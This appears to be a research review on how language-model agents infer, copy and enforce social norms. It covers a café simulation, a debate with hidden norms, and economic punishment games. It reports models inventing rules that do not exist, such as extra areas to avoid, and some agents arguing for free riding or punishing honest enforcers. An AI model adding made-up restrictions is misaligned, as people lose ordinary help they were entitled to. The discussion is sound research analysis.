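In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that nobody may move within six squares of a character from another group. The café was busy and only 15 squares long, so such a rule would have stopped almost everyone from moving. Between steps 40 and 96, other characters broke the supposed rule 173 times without getting a red cross. The model dropped its guess only at step 96, when it got a red cross itself.

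The possibility that the café missed some violations would not justify this. Even if it overlooked half of them, the chance of ten in a row going unpunished would be less than one in a thousand.

The test's design may have made models more likely to neglect their neighbours. The text prompt included a notice whenever the newcomer got a red cross, and the newcomer's memory covered its last ten steps and up to five of its earlier violations. A neighbour's cross appeared only in the picture, for a single step, and entered the memory only if the model mentioned it in its reasoning. This can't fully explain the 173 moves, because about three new moves took place in plain view at every step. Rerunning the test with every red cross recorded in the memory would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

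The stronger models also tended to write down norms that didn't exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% were unfounded additions and another 29% merely repeated its instructions. In one café where the queue bent to the left, it correctly worked out how to join the line, wait and move up, but it added a compulsory route to the exit and several areas to keep out of. These additions barely lower joint success, because a newcomer can take a needless detour and still finish its errand without a violation. They could matter more in a real home, where a robot that avoids the kitchen because of an imaginary rule may fail to make the residents' lunch.

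Models can also have trouble learning from others when there are no norms to learn. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), groups of ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown payoffs. Before choosing, each agent could see what one peer had just picked and earned, but looking used up part of a limited text allowance. A simple algorithm earned more when it could observe peers, but three fairly small language models did not do reliably better than copies of themselves working alone with the same text allowance.

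The reason was almost the opposite of the problem in the café, where the models neglected their neighbours. Here the models copied their peers readily and often well. When GPT-OSS-20B used a copied option, that option was better than anything the model had found by itself in 93.2% of the cases that the researchers could compare. But groups of GPT-OSS-20B agents then settled on a few options and stopped exploring. Qwen3-14B often used up its available text deciding whom to copy, before it had made its choice. Nobody punished anyone in this experiment, so it is only indirect evidence about norms, but it suggests that the café result does not reflect a general inability of language models to use what others do.

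### Training a model to learn norms

Li and colleagues also tried to improve a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by training it on 33 of the norms. They trained a separate version of the model for each of four kinds of exercise, then tested the versions on the other 17 norms, which came from the same four families.

| Exercise | Accuracy on the exercise, before and after | Joint success on new norms |
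|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% |
| Pick the true norm from a list | 16.6% to 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permissible move | 26.0% to 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether someone else's move breaks the norm | 53.4% to 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choose moves and judge others' moves | 39.7% to 70.2% | 13.7% |

The best result was seven successful errands out of 51 (three for each of 17 norms), and the next best was two. Practising both skills together probably helped, but a difference of five errands is too small to rank the methods with confidence. The version that only judged others also started at a disadvantage because, unlike the other three, it had not learned from other models' successful runs before its exercises.

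Training raised accuracy on every exercise by at least 26 percentage points, but little of this improvement carried over to the café. Each exercise provided a ready-made history and a single question about it, whereas a newcomer in the café has to gather its own evidence and keep revising its guess over 200 steps. Even after training, the model's guesses hardly changed when it watched its neighbours. A larger model might gain more from the same exercises, but Li and colleagues trained only this one.

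Simple game-playing programs learned even less from penalties alone. The researchers trained them by trial and error over a million steps, with a separate program for each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one design finished every errand in the café, but its joint success was 6.7%. With the penalties, it resembled the newcomer that always goes round the rug, except that it seldom delivered the trays. Its task success fell to 10.7%, its joint success was 8.0%, and it spent more than half its steps waiting.

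### How the café differs from a care home

In the formal definition, a newcomer is unsure both which actions are impermissible and how people will respond to them. In the café, the newcomer is unsure only which actions are impermissible, because every violation immediately brings the same red cross. The simulation imposes the cross automatically, without any character deciding to. The café may therefore test whether a model can discover a hidden rule, as in a puzzle, more than whether it can read a community. Failure there is still informative, because learning a norm requires working out a rule from examples. But a model that did perfectly in the café might still miss subtler reactions, such as a frown.

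Unreliable sanctions would also make the reasoning harder. In the original example, a single crossing settled whether the rug was forbidden. Suppose instead that the care home's staff react to only half of all steps on a forbidden rug. A newcomer who crosses once without a reaction should still think there is a one in three chance that the rug is forbidden, and after three crossings without a reaction, a one in nine chance.

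Delay also makes a sanction harder to interpret, because an assistant who finds her colleagues silent at lunch must search a whole morning's actions for the cause. Current systems seem to have trouble learning from vague sanctions. In *Reading the Room*, where the community's only sanction is to withhold its answers, newcomers with only a memory of past rounds mostly failed to learn the norm.

The hidden norm also stays the same throughout. In a care home, everyone may start taking a different path through the common room within a week of a resident with a walking frame moving in. A test could change the norm halfway through the learning stage and record how long the newcomer takes to notice. The models might miss such a change, given how little their guesses improved after the first 50 steps. Fixing the guess before the test makes the results easier to interpret, but it takes away a newcomer's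 normal chance to correct a mistake.

The scripted neighbours make the café's rule easier to infer because they never disagree about it or let a friend get away with breaking it, so their behaviour is unusually clear evidence. But they also never warn a newcomer or explain what went wrong, and the newcomer can't ask, which makes the test harder. In a real home, asking a colleague is often the quickest way to learn a norm, and a model that would have asked gets no credit for it. The café may also underrate models because it has one arbitrary norm, without the many related rules that Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell expect to help a newcomer.

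Finally, the instructions tell the newcomer that a norm may exist and that its job is to find it, which nobody tells a new human assistant on her first day. This hint could matter a great deal, since Zhao and colleagues found that a broad reminder doubled Gemini 3 Pro's compliance with norms it presumably already knew. A stricter test would give the newcomer only its errand, leave the red crosses unexplained, and check whether it tries to work out what they mean.

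## Telling an enforced norm from a mere habit

A new assistant in a care home notices that whenever her colleagues enter a bedroom, they flick the light switch, say "only me", put the towels to the left of the basin and leave the door ajar. Only flicking the switch is a norm, because anyone who forgets it gets a sharp look, while nobody minds where the towels go. But if her colleagues always do all four, she can't tell which one is enforced by watching them. *Reading the Room* calls this the attribution problem.

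Copying all four habits keeps her out of trouble, but she doesn't learn which are norms, just as the newcomer that always walked round the rug never learned whether it could cross. To find out, she has to leave out a habit or see a colleague do so. Suppose she knows that exactly one of the four is a norm and that every violation brings a sharp look. On her first visit she leaves out two habits and learns from the reaction which pair contains the norm. On her second visit she leaves out one of that pair and learns which of the two it is. On average, she gets one sharp look over the two visits. If any number of the four might be norms, she needs four visits, leaving out a different habit each time.

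It makes sense for a newcomer to copy everything while the habits take little effort, but it becomes wasteful once they take up much of her day. Copying everything also makes her compliance hard to interpret, because someone who does so keeps the norm as reliably as someone who has identified it. Testers can tell the two apart by adding behaviour that nobody enforces and making it laborious to copy. Psychologists have already done both with children.

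### Children who copy pointless actions

*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* traces the finding of over-imitation to an experiment by Horner and Whiten, in which three- and four-year-olds copied an adult's actions on a transparent puzzle box even when the actions plainly did nothing to release the reward. Later studies found over-imitation in adults and across cultures, but not in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans, which skip any step they recognise as irrelevant.

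Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a typical procedure. An adult taps a box with a stick, opens its door and takes out a reward. On their turn, children under two often just open the door, while most older children tap first. A puppet then opens the door without tapping, and many children object with remarks such as "You have to knock!" This objection is good evidence that they take the tapping for a norm, because a child who merely thought that tapping unlocked the door would have just seen it open without tapping.

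Psychologists have also proposed that children copy to be liked, or because they assume that every deliberate action helps to produce the result. Keupp and colleagues report a growing consensus that no single explanation covers every case. Mistaken beliefs about causes can't explain all of the copying. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62% of the children copied at least one unnecessary action, and older children did so more. Children who copied an action later rated it sillier than children who had left it out did.

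Children also copy selectively. They copy more if the adult says "this is how daxing is done" than if the adult invites them to open the box, and more in front of the people who showed them the actions than in private. In a 2016 experiment by Keupp and colleagues, the pointless action sometimes destroyed something valuable that belonged to someone else. Children then copied it less often and criticized others less for leaving it out. They still copied the destructive action more when the adult had presented the whole sequence as a convention, so they seem to have weighed the convention against the damage.

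Some studies find people less selective than this. In an experiment by Zhao (2023), children who understood that the goal was to build a tower put finishing it ahead of collecting marshmallows, at a considerable loss to themselves. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high rates of copying among children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment, which it considers consistent with fairly indiscriminate copying. People may not drop every habit that works against them, so it would be unfair to expect a machine to do so.

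### A debate with a hidden norm

Wynn, Satija and colleagues built the debating community in *Reading the Room* to find out whether language models are selective. Two established members and a newcomer answer 50 difficult multiple-choice questions. They discuss each question for three rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasoning. The members share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its latest message follows the community's norm. Otherwise they reply "No response." The newcomer is a small model, Gemma-3 4B, which answers more questions correctly when it can read the others' reasoning, so exclusion is a penalty.

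The researchers made up 48 norms that were unlikely to be in a model's training data. One requires a check mark in every message, another limits messages to fewer than 30 words, and a third replaces "and" with the invented word "drendal". The newcomer only watches at first, then takes part more often as the questions go on. Its instructions don't mention a norm, but they tell it to re-establish dialogue if the others avoid discussion.

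A newcomer with only a record of its last ten debates did badly, answering fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Even Claude Sonnet, a far more capable model, rarely kept the norm in this condition. Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a component that edits the newcomer's message to fit the norm before the others read it. They tried four kinds, each powered by several different language models:

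| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match the patterns in past conversations, without stating a norm |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the norm in a sentence or two, using the members' conversations, then edits the message to fit |
| Contrastive | Compares the members' messages with rejected ones from the newcomer, and looks for the simplest rule that explains the difference |
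| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the norm to be, notes what is still unclear, and revises its own guess |

The modules helped, and Direct Edit did best, keeping the norm about 61% of the time. Results also depended on the model inside the module. Gemma 4 31B averaged 68.5%, compared with about 35% each for Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano.

The researchers conclude that a newcomer needs such a component to learn norms. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the prompts for three of the modules also revealed that a hidden norm existed. That hint can't explain all of the improvement, since Direct Edit did best without it. But the comparison would have been fairer if the newcomer with only its memory had received the same hint.

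These scores also reflect how well a model can carry out a norm once it has found it. Across modules and models, newcomers included the check mark 79.0% of the time but used the word "true" exactly twice only 5.9% of the time. A module could identify the second norm correctly and still miscount. The exact word sometimes mattered too. With Qwen3 8B as the Direct Edit module, the newcomer learned to begin its messages with "gramblix" 62.0% of the time but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time, although the two norms were otherwise identical.

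### Copying quirks along with the norm

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members quirks that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might be to include a smiley face, while one member also wrote entirely in lower case. They measured over-imitation as the share of exchanges in which the newcomer copied any of these quirks.

The setups that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module wrote that every message needed a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another, where the norm was to include a star, the Contrastive module listed "velmish" as required and missed the star.

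To make copying take up space needed for the answer, the researchers then limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or listing at least twelve numbered steps. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. Nearly every combination of module and model became worse at answering the questions and at following the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules, both measures fell by more than half.

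The researchers interpret this as a failure to be selective where children would be. Their evidence is less direct than in the child experiments, where psychologists counted how often children copied an action that put them at a disadvantage. Wynn and colleagues infer that copying continued because the losses were greatest where copying had been most common. That is plausible, but some losses could also have come from a module deleting the required check mark while shortening a long answer to 200 words. Counting the sonnets would show how much of the loss came from copying.

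The modules' instructions may also explain some of the copying. Direct Edit is prompted to make the message consistent with the communication patterns in past conversations, so if one member always uses a star, adding a star follows the prompt. Infer + Edit works only from conversations in which members keep the norm, so it has no information about which of the newcomer's messages they rejected.

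Contrastive and Theory of Mind provide a fairer test, because they are prompted to find the simplest rule that fits the evidence. If one member always uses a star and another never does, yet both take part freely, the star is probably not a norm for everyone. These two modules copied somewhat less than the others, which suggests that attending to sanctions helps. But they still copied, which is the study's best evidence that the models inside them had trouble telling norms from habits.

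Even here, the Theory of Mind prompt is flawed because it checks whether every message from the newcomer breaks the supposed norm. If the module correctly guesses that the norm is the lightning bolt and the newcomer starts to include one, the guess fails the check because some of the newcomer's messages now comply. The researchers acknowledge that assuming every message is a violation can be inappropriate once the newcomer complies. The check also leaves out the most useful evidence available, since an accepted message with a lightning bolt and no star shows that the star is unnecessary.

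### An irrelevant habit in the café

Li and colleagues checked for copying in the café, and their result seems to suggest the opposite. Alongside each of eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered, they gave all the background characters an unenforced habit. The habit was leaving by the same door when the norm concerned how or when to move, and pausing after every move when it concerned access or shared resources.

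GPT-5.6 Sol stayed perfect on six norms but did worse on the two that forbade a particular door. It never named the habit as the norm, but when the forbidden door was the bottom one, it overlooked the door and invented a norm of queueing and giving way to explain the characters' pauses.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could account for the different results:

| | Debate | Café |
|---|---|---|
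| Model inferring the norm | Models such as Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Who has the irrelevant habit | Individual members | Every background character |
| Sanction | "No response." | A red cross on the offender |
| Norms | Included many the models could barely follow | Eight that the model had already mastered |
| What counts as failure | Copying the habit | Breaking the norm, not finishing the errand, or naming the habit as the norm |

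The last row means the results don't directly contradict each other. A newcomer in the café could copy the pauses and still achieve joint success, because an errand allows 100 turns and the café is only 15 squares long. Copying the choice of door is riskier because, for norms about movement, the newcomer's instructions usually specify which door to leave by, and following the crowd through another one would make the errand fail. The check is therefore better evidence against copying doors than against copying pauses. Li and colleagues also record how many steps each errand takes, which could show whether the model had slowed down.

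### Why the results might differ

The difference may come from the models. In the debate, greater skill at following norms went with more copying, which gives no reason to expect a stronger model to be more selective. But most of those models were small, and small open models hardly ever succeeded in the café, so GPT-5.6 Sol may reason about norms in ways they can't. Strong models still infer norms that don't exist. Claude Opus 5 did so in the café, where 41% of its unfounded rules were about places to use or avoid. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate, with and without a module, would test this explanation.

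The sanctions differ just as much. In the café, a red cross identifies the offender and appears straight after a single move, and the instructions explain what it means. In the debate, the reply "No response." applies to a whole message, which might have gone wrong in its length, symbols, opening word or anything else. The newcomer's own instructions don't say that this reply is a punishment, although the researchers told the Infer + Edit and Contrastive modules that breaking the norm brings unhelpful replies. The café newcomer also gets easy evidence that the pauses aren't enforced whenever it moves twice in a row without a cross. During its learning stage it can watch a character who ignores the norm, whereas the debate's members never break theirs, so the newcomer there sees no one else punished.

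A tester could narrow this gap by having the debate's members reply "You have broken our norm" without saying which norm. If copying then fell sharply, much of the earlier trouble would have come from not recognising silence as a sanction. That would still be a weakness in a care home, where people often show disapproval silently.

The choice of norms also makes the café result hard to interpret. It could have made GPT-5.6 Sol look better by leaving out norms the model was unsure about, where an irrelevant habit is most likely to mislead. But it could also have made the model look worse. Each perfect score came from only six errands, and a model that succeeds on 90% of errands has a 53% chance of getting all six right. Such a model would often score lower on a second attempt even without an added distraction. Some of the decline on the two door norms may therefore be due to chance, though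 the bottom-door case looks like a real effect because the model's own guess mentions the pauses.

The debate is good evidence that small models, given these modules, copy habits along with norms. It does not support the broader claim in *Reading the Room* that current AI systems in general cannot tell the two apart. The café shows that one leading model can sometimes ignore an irrelevant habit when the sanctions are clearly marked and the norm is easy for it.

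Neither experiment included a participant who skipped a step, as the puppet did when it opened the box without tapping. In the debate, a tester could introduce a second newcomer that uses the lightning bolt but not the star, and ask the first newcomer to correct any mistakes. If the first newcomer uses the star but doesn't tell the second to, it may be copying out of caution, as the new assistant does when she puts the towels on the left just in case. If it tells the second to add the star, it has mistaken a habit for a norm.

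## Enforcing norms on others

An assistant who frowns at a colleague for gossiping about a resident shows she knows the norm and helps keep it in force. Some theorists think taking part in norms requires both. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, for example, describes people as intrinsically motivated by a norm if they want, as an end in itself, to comply with it and make others comply.

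In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell give a reason that doesn't depend on such motives. They build on a model by Hadfield and Barry Weingast that explains compliance through punishment. If people reliably punish the same behaviour, even selfish people will avoid it. It is harder to explain why anyone punishes, because punishing takes effort and may start a quarrel, while the whole group gets the benefit.

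The model covers third-party punishment, which is punishment by someone the violation did not harm. If one resident takes another's pudding, the victim snapping at her is retaliation, while someone else at the table telling her off is third-party punishment. Third-party punishment follows the group's standard rather than the victim's own sense of right and wrong, which guides retaliation. It also protects people who can't hit back. The two can overlap, because the essay also counts it as third-party punishment when bystanders tolerate retaliation only if the group's norms justify it.

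Norms can survive without sanctions if people are already disposed to follow them. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), simulated agents inferred norms from one another's behaviour and maintained them as members came and went, without punishing anyone. But the researchers had built the agents to comply with whatever norms they inferred, so the study does not explain why an agent would want to comply.

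Current newcomer tests don't measure enforcement. In the café that Li and colleagues built, the newcomer can't sanction anyone, and in *Reading the Room*, only the established members exclude others. The formal measures of competence and compliance count only the newcomer's own payoffs and violations, so failing to sanction someone would lower the newcomer's score only in a community that punishes people for letting violations pass. In other communities, a newcomer gets the best competence score by leaving the punishing to others.

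### What arbitrary norms are for

When everyone is behaving well, it is hard to tell whether a group would still punish violations. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argued that arbitrary norms, or "silly rules", make it easier to tell. Their example is the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, whose men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They keep the arrows warm in smoke, although a cold arrow presumably works as well. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes unusually long arrows with brightly coloured feathers, and the others mock him. His feathers harm nobody, but anyone who hears the mockery learns that people in the village still enforce their norms.

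In the researchers' model, two members of a group, a potential victim and a bystander, meet someone who might break a norm. Some members always punish when they are bystanders, which slightly lowers their own payoff, and the rest never do. The potential offender breaks the norm only if the bystander is a non-punisher. Under an important norm, the victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. Under an arbitrary norm, the victim neither gains nor loses points but still learns which type the bystander is. Members can leave the group for a payoff of 0, so staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the others are punishers.

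Suppose that 60% of a group's members are punishers, but after some upheaval, members are only as confident in that figure as about two observations would make them. A member who then meets a single non-punisher lowers her estimate to 40%, and she may leave a group that was worth staying in. If she were as confident as 50 observations would make her, she would lower the estimate only to 59%. Arbitrary norms give her more observations without exposing her to more losses.

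Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members who were uncertain about one another. When nine in ten interactions concerned arbitrary norms and punishing was a small burden, about 75% of the groups survived, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer arbitrary norms lost most of their members even when they survived. When the share of punishers had in fact fallen to 40%, groups with many arbitrary norms broke up sooner, which was better for their members. When members were already confident about one another, arbitrary norms were only harmful, and groups with many of them collapsed if punishing was a large burden.

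### Practising punishment

The 2018 model fixed in advance who would punish. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) studied whether arbitrary norms help agents learn to punish. The agents were small neural networks that learned from scratch by trial and error. Groups of eight, drawn from a population of twelve, gathered berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous and, 100 steps later, reduced the value of every subsequent berry to 1 point. The delay made it hard to work out which berry had caused the loss.

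Any agent could fire a beam at another, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some populations the poisonous berry was taboo. Eating it changed how the eater looked to the others, and whoever then hit the eater received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Other populations had a second taboo, on a harmless berry.

The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when eating it was taboo, and they became better at punishing offenders first. Adding the arbitrary taboo on a harmless berry led to more punishment early on and less time spent poisoned later. Köster and colleagues explain that hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever norm was broken, whereas an agent has to learn to comply with each norm separately. The taboo on the harmless berry therefore gave the agents extra practice at enforcement. In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve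 the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), some populations with only the poison taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but populations with both taboos did not.

The arbitrary taboo raised the group's total earnings only in the middle of training. Each correct punishment reduced the group's earnings by a net 20 points, and each mistaken one by 55. The researchers also supplied the norms and rewarded agents for enforcing them, so the simulation doesn't explain why anyone would punish others at a loss to themselves.

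Later studies, such as *Reading the Room*, used arbitrary norms mainly to test whether language models could learn them. Researchers instead used games from economics and political science to study punishment by language models.

### Punishing at one's own expense

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) has twelve copies of a model play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds, the agents form pairs, and one member of each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives double that amount. All the agents gain if everyone gives, but in the short run an agent is better off keeping everything. After the last round, the richest six survive, and six new agents write their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. This continues for ten generations.

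In Vallinder and Hughes's game, donors can see how the recipient treated an earlier partner. An agent that gives to everyone, including misers, seems generous but leaves others to discipline the misers. Game theorists call such an agent a second-order free rider. In a second version of the game, donors can also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. Vallinder and Hughes designed the pairings to prevent direct reciprocity, so that punishment would not simply be revenge.

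Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in 14.29% of encounters and ended up with far fewer resources than it did without the option to punish. GPT-4o punished in 1.65%, with little effect on its resources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished in only 0.06% and ended up with more resources. If that figure covers every game in all five runs, Claude punished about four times in 7,200 encounters. The threat of punishment alone may have produced the gain, since the instructions warned agents that others might punish them. But the runs varied so much that some of the gain could be due to chance.

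The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed in 1986 that groups might sustain enforcement through metanorms, such as a norm of punishing people who don't punish cheats. Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, looked for metanorms among seven GPT-4 agents, each told how bold and how vengeful to be. Taking a test honestly earned an agent about 50 points, and cheating added 30. The agents then discussed their scores, and any agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another.

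In two of ten discussions among bold, vengeful agents, nearly everyone cheated, and agents who punished cheating were punished for disrupting order. In two others, an honest agent punished a cheat and another cheat retaliated. These reactions do govern punishment, but they protect cheating. Horiguchi and colleagues say in their summary that agents developed norms against failing to punish, but they describe no case of such a norm.

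In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent joined either a group with sanctions or one without, and decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pool. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6, and the group's members shared it equally. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

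Suppose all seven agents join the group with sanctions. If each contributes all 20 of its tokens, each gets 1.6 × 140 ÷ 7 = 32 tokens from the pool and keeps the extra 20, for a total of 52. If one agent contributes nothing, each share of the pool falls to 1.6 × 120 ÷ 7 = 27.43, but the free rider keeps the 20 tokens it didn't contribute. The table shows what happens if the other six can each spend one token to punish it.

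| Contributors who punish | Free rider gets | Each punisher gets | Each other contributor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.43 | – | 47.43 |
| Five | 52.43 | 46.43 | 47.43 |
| All six | 49.43 | 46.43 | – |

Contributing earns 52 tokens, and free riding earns less than that only if all six punish. But each of the six could save a token by leaving the punishment to the other five, and if just one does, free riding again earns more than contributing.

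The next table compares four of the models with people who played a similar game in 2006. The figure for people choosing sanctions comes from the final rounds.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.62% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.52% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.07 | 100.00% | 0.71 |
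| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.00% | 0.60 |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models generally contributed less than the others, and o1-mini often argued explicitly for free riding. Every model tested rewarded more often than it punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt that the models understood deterrence. In the worked example, six tokens of punishment are enough to make free riding unprofitable, while rewards would take sixteen tokens for each contributor to have the same effect. Llama-3.3-70B contributed as much as people did but hardly punished at all, so high contributions are poor evidence that a model enforces norms.

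### What newer experiments add

All the models in those three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and studies from 2026 disagree about whether punishment helps. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), punishment did not increase cooperation in models of any size tested, and agents who contributed more were punished more. Where this pattern was strongest, it was already present in the first round, when there was nothing yet to retaliate against. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports the opposite result from a single comparison. Contributions fell from 46% to zero without punishment, but rose from 49% to 56% with it and stayed there even though the agents stopped punishing after the start.

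The instructions can also make a model look like a better enforcer than it is. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), the prompt states that agents may sanction players who took too much from a shared resource, so an agent that punishes the right players may only be following the hint. Other researchers have given particular roles the power to punish. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adds managers and elections, and *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) examines corruption in groups where one leader can fine everyone else.

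These games don't test whether an agent can enforce a norm that it has had to discover. A tester could add this to the café by letting the newcomer, once it has learned the norm, spend points to give other characters a red cross. If it punishes only the violations that harm it, it is retaliating. The tester should also include behaviour that is odd but permitted, because an agent that simply dislikes unfamiliar behaviour would punish that too. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much human enforcement may come simply from liking familiar behaviour and disliking the unfamiliar.

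### Whether AI systems should enforce norms

One objection to AI enforcers is that they may punish too much, as Gemini 1.5 Flash did when each unit it spent on punishment destroyed two more. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* points out that societies also differ in how they enforce their norms. An AI that knows what a community forbids can therefore still punish too much, since a reprimand that is normal in one workplace may be humiliating in another.

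AI enforcers could also defend bad norms. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, cite a finding by Boyd and Richerson that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group. The GPT-4 agents who punished honest enforcers are a small example. In a care home, staff who cover up one another's mistakes might shun anyone who reports them, and an AI system that learned norms from their reactions could end up joining in. (Anagnou and Salge also object that in such games the experimenters supply what the agents care about, which matters for whether groups of AI systems have norms of their own.)

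AI enforcers could also weaken people's control over their norms. People often abandon a norm by no longer minding when someone breaks it. If staff stop caring whether colleagues wear cardigans over their uniforms, but a monitoring system keeps reporting every cardigan, the norm survives without their support. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots that can't keep up with such changes may perpetuate obsolete norms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether robots that enforced arbitrary norms would make those norms less useful as signals. Automatic enforcement probably would, since a sanction would no longer show whether people still cared.

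Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, who also want people to keep control of their norms, argue that AI agents that never sanction anyone would do damage too. Today, a supplier that ignores court orders risks losing customers who disapprove. If AI agents take over the buying and consider only price and quality, the supplier has less reason to obey the courts. The 2018 model gives a rough idea of how such agents could weaken a group. In the model, a group with 60 punishers among its 100 members is worth belonging to, but if 20 agents that never punish join, only half the members are punishers and the advantage of belonging is gone.

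This is a good argument against indifferent machines, particularly where they replace people who would have sanctioned violations, but it doesn't justify every kind of sanction. The essay rules out agents that press trading partners not to support a particular political party. It calls for institutions under people's control to decide what is punishable. An agent could also limit itself to sanctions that people still use, and stop when they stop. But it would have to take its cues from people, because AI agents that followed one another could go on enforcing a norm that no person still supported.

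## Recognising institutions, roles and authority

An AI agent that takes guidance from people needs to know whose instructions to follow when they disagree. Suppose a resident's daughter asks a new care assistant to give her father his sleeping pill at eight, the nurse in charge tells the assistant to give it at ten, and an old notice in the corridor lists nine. The assistant should follow the nurse, but she can't tell this from the three instructions alone, because it depends on knowing what a nurse in charge is.

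Engineers can describe a role without saying where its authority comes from. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) defines an institution by its roles, actions, objects and norms, then matches these to the people and things available. When children play football in a meadow, two trees can serve as a goal and Tom can be the goalkeeper. A team of robots can use the same institution with different players and objects. This helps plan what a robot goalkeeper should do, but it doesn't explain why players accept a referee's decisions. Two theories of institutions explain this differently, and a machine can meet one theory's requirements much more easily than the other's.

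### Searle: statuses that people accept

In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle explains institutions with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". For example, two trees can count as a goal in a particular game. A shoe works because of its physical structure, but a twenty-euro note works only because people accept it as money. Searle calls the note's function a status function, and a judge's power to silence a litigant is another example.

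Statuses build on one another. Certain noises count as a sentence, certain sentences as a promise, certain promises as a contract, and certain contracts as a marriage. People can also create a status without any existing rule. If colleagues say they had better not decide anything until Sally arrives, they are already treating her as the boss. In Searle's view, people create and maintain every status by representing it as existing. For example, a chair ends a meeting by saying that it is adjourned. This is why he thinks a society could have language without money, but not the reverse.

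Every status brings powers, such as rights, duties and permissions. Someone who recognises a duty has a reason to act that doesn't depend on what they want to do. Searle, for example, has promised to give a lecture, so he has a reason to get out of bed even if he would rather stay there or visit a museum.

On Searle's account, a banknote can hold a status without a mind, and a corporation can hold one without even a body. An AI system could therefore become a prescriber or a treasurer as soon as people accepted it as one. Helping to sustain other people's statuses would be harder, because the system would need to share in accepting them and recognise duties as reasons to act. Searle also held that mental states are biological, so he would not have regarded a machine's correct behaviour as enough for this.

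Tuomela (2002), in *Searle, Collective Intentionality, and Social Institutions*, objects that Searle's theory is too narrow because it leaves out institutions that rest only on what people expect of one another, and that its emphasis on rights and duties suits money better than it suits some other practices. For example, staff who always gather for tea at four because each knows the others expect it may have an institution, even though they have given no one a new power. If Tuomela is right, a machine could take part in some institutions without meeting all of Searle's requirements.

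Searle says that statuses tend to work best when people don't notice them. A test should therefore not require an agent to explain what makes a nurse's instruction binding, because many competent assistants couldn't either.

### Hadfield and Weingast: a shared source of rulings

Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast model agents who care only about their own interests. Their theory relies on third-party punishment, which deters people only if enough others punish the same things. Suppose that borrowing a resident's newspaper is worth 3 points to a care assistant, and that each colleague who criticises her takes away 1. If two of her six colleagues happen to think it wrong, she loses 2 points and keeps borrowing. If the nurse in charge has said it is wrong and all six colleagues follow that judgement, she would lose 6 points, so she stops.

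Hadfield and Weingast call the source that a group follows in this way a classification institution, because it classifies behaviour as punishable or not. It may be a chief, a council of elders or a court, or it may be entirely informal, in which case a newcomer can learn what is punishable only by watching and asking. Hadfield argues that as groups grow and become more varied, they need an identifiable source to settle ambiguous cases.

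The source of a group's rules doesn't need any force of its own. Even a court order has no effect if officials and citizens all ignore it. Hadfield and Weingast argue that the source needs qualities such as stability, clarity, generality and neutrality to keep people's voluntary support. A group that trusts its source can change a rule without falling into disorder, as many countries did when they made seatbelts compulsory.

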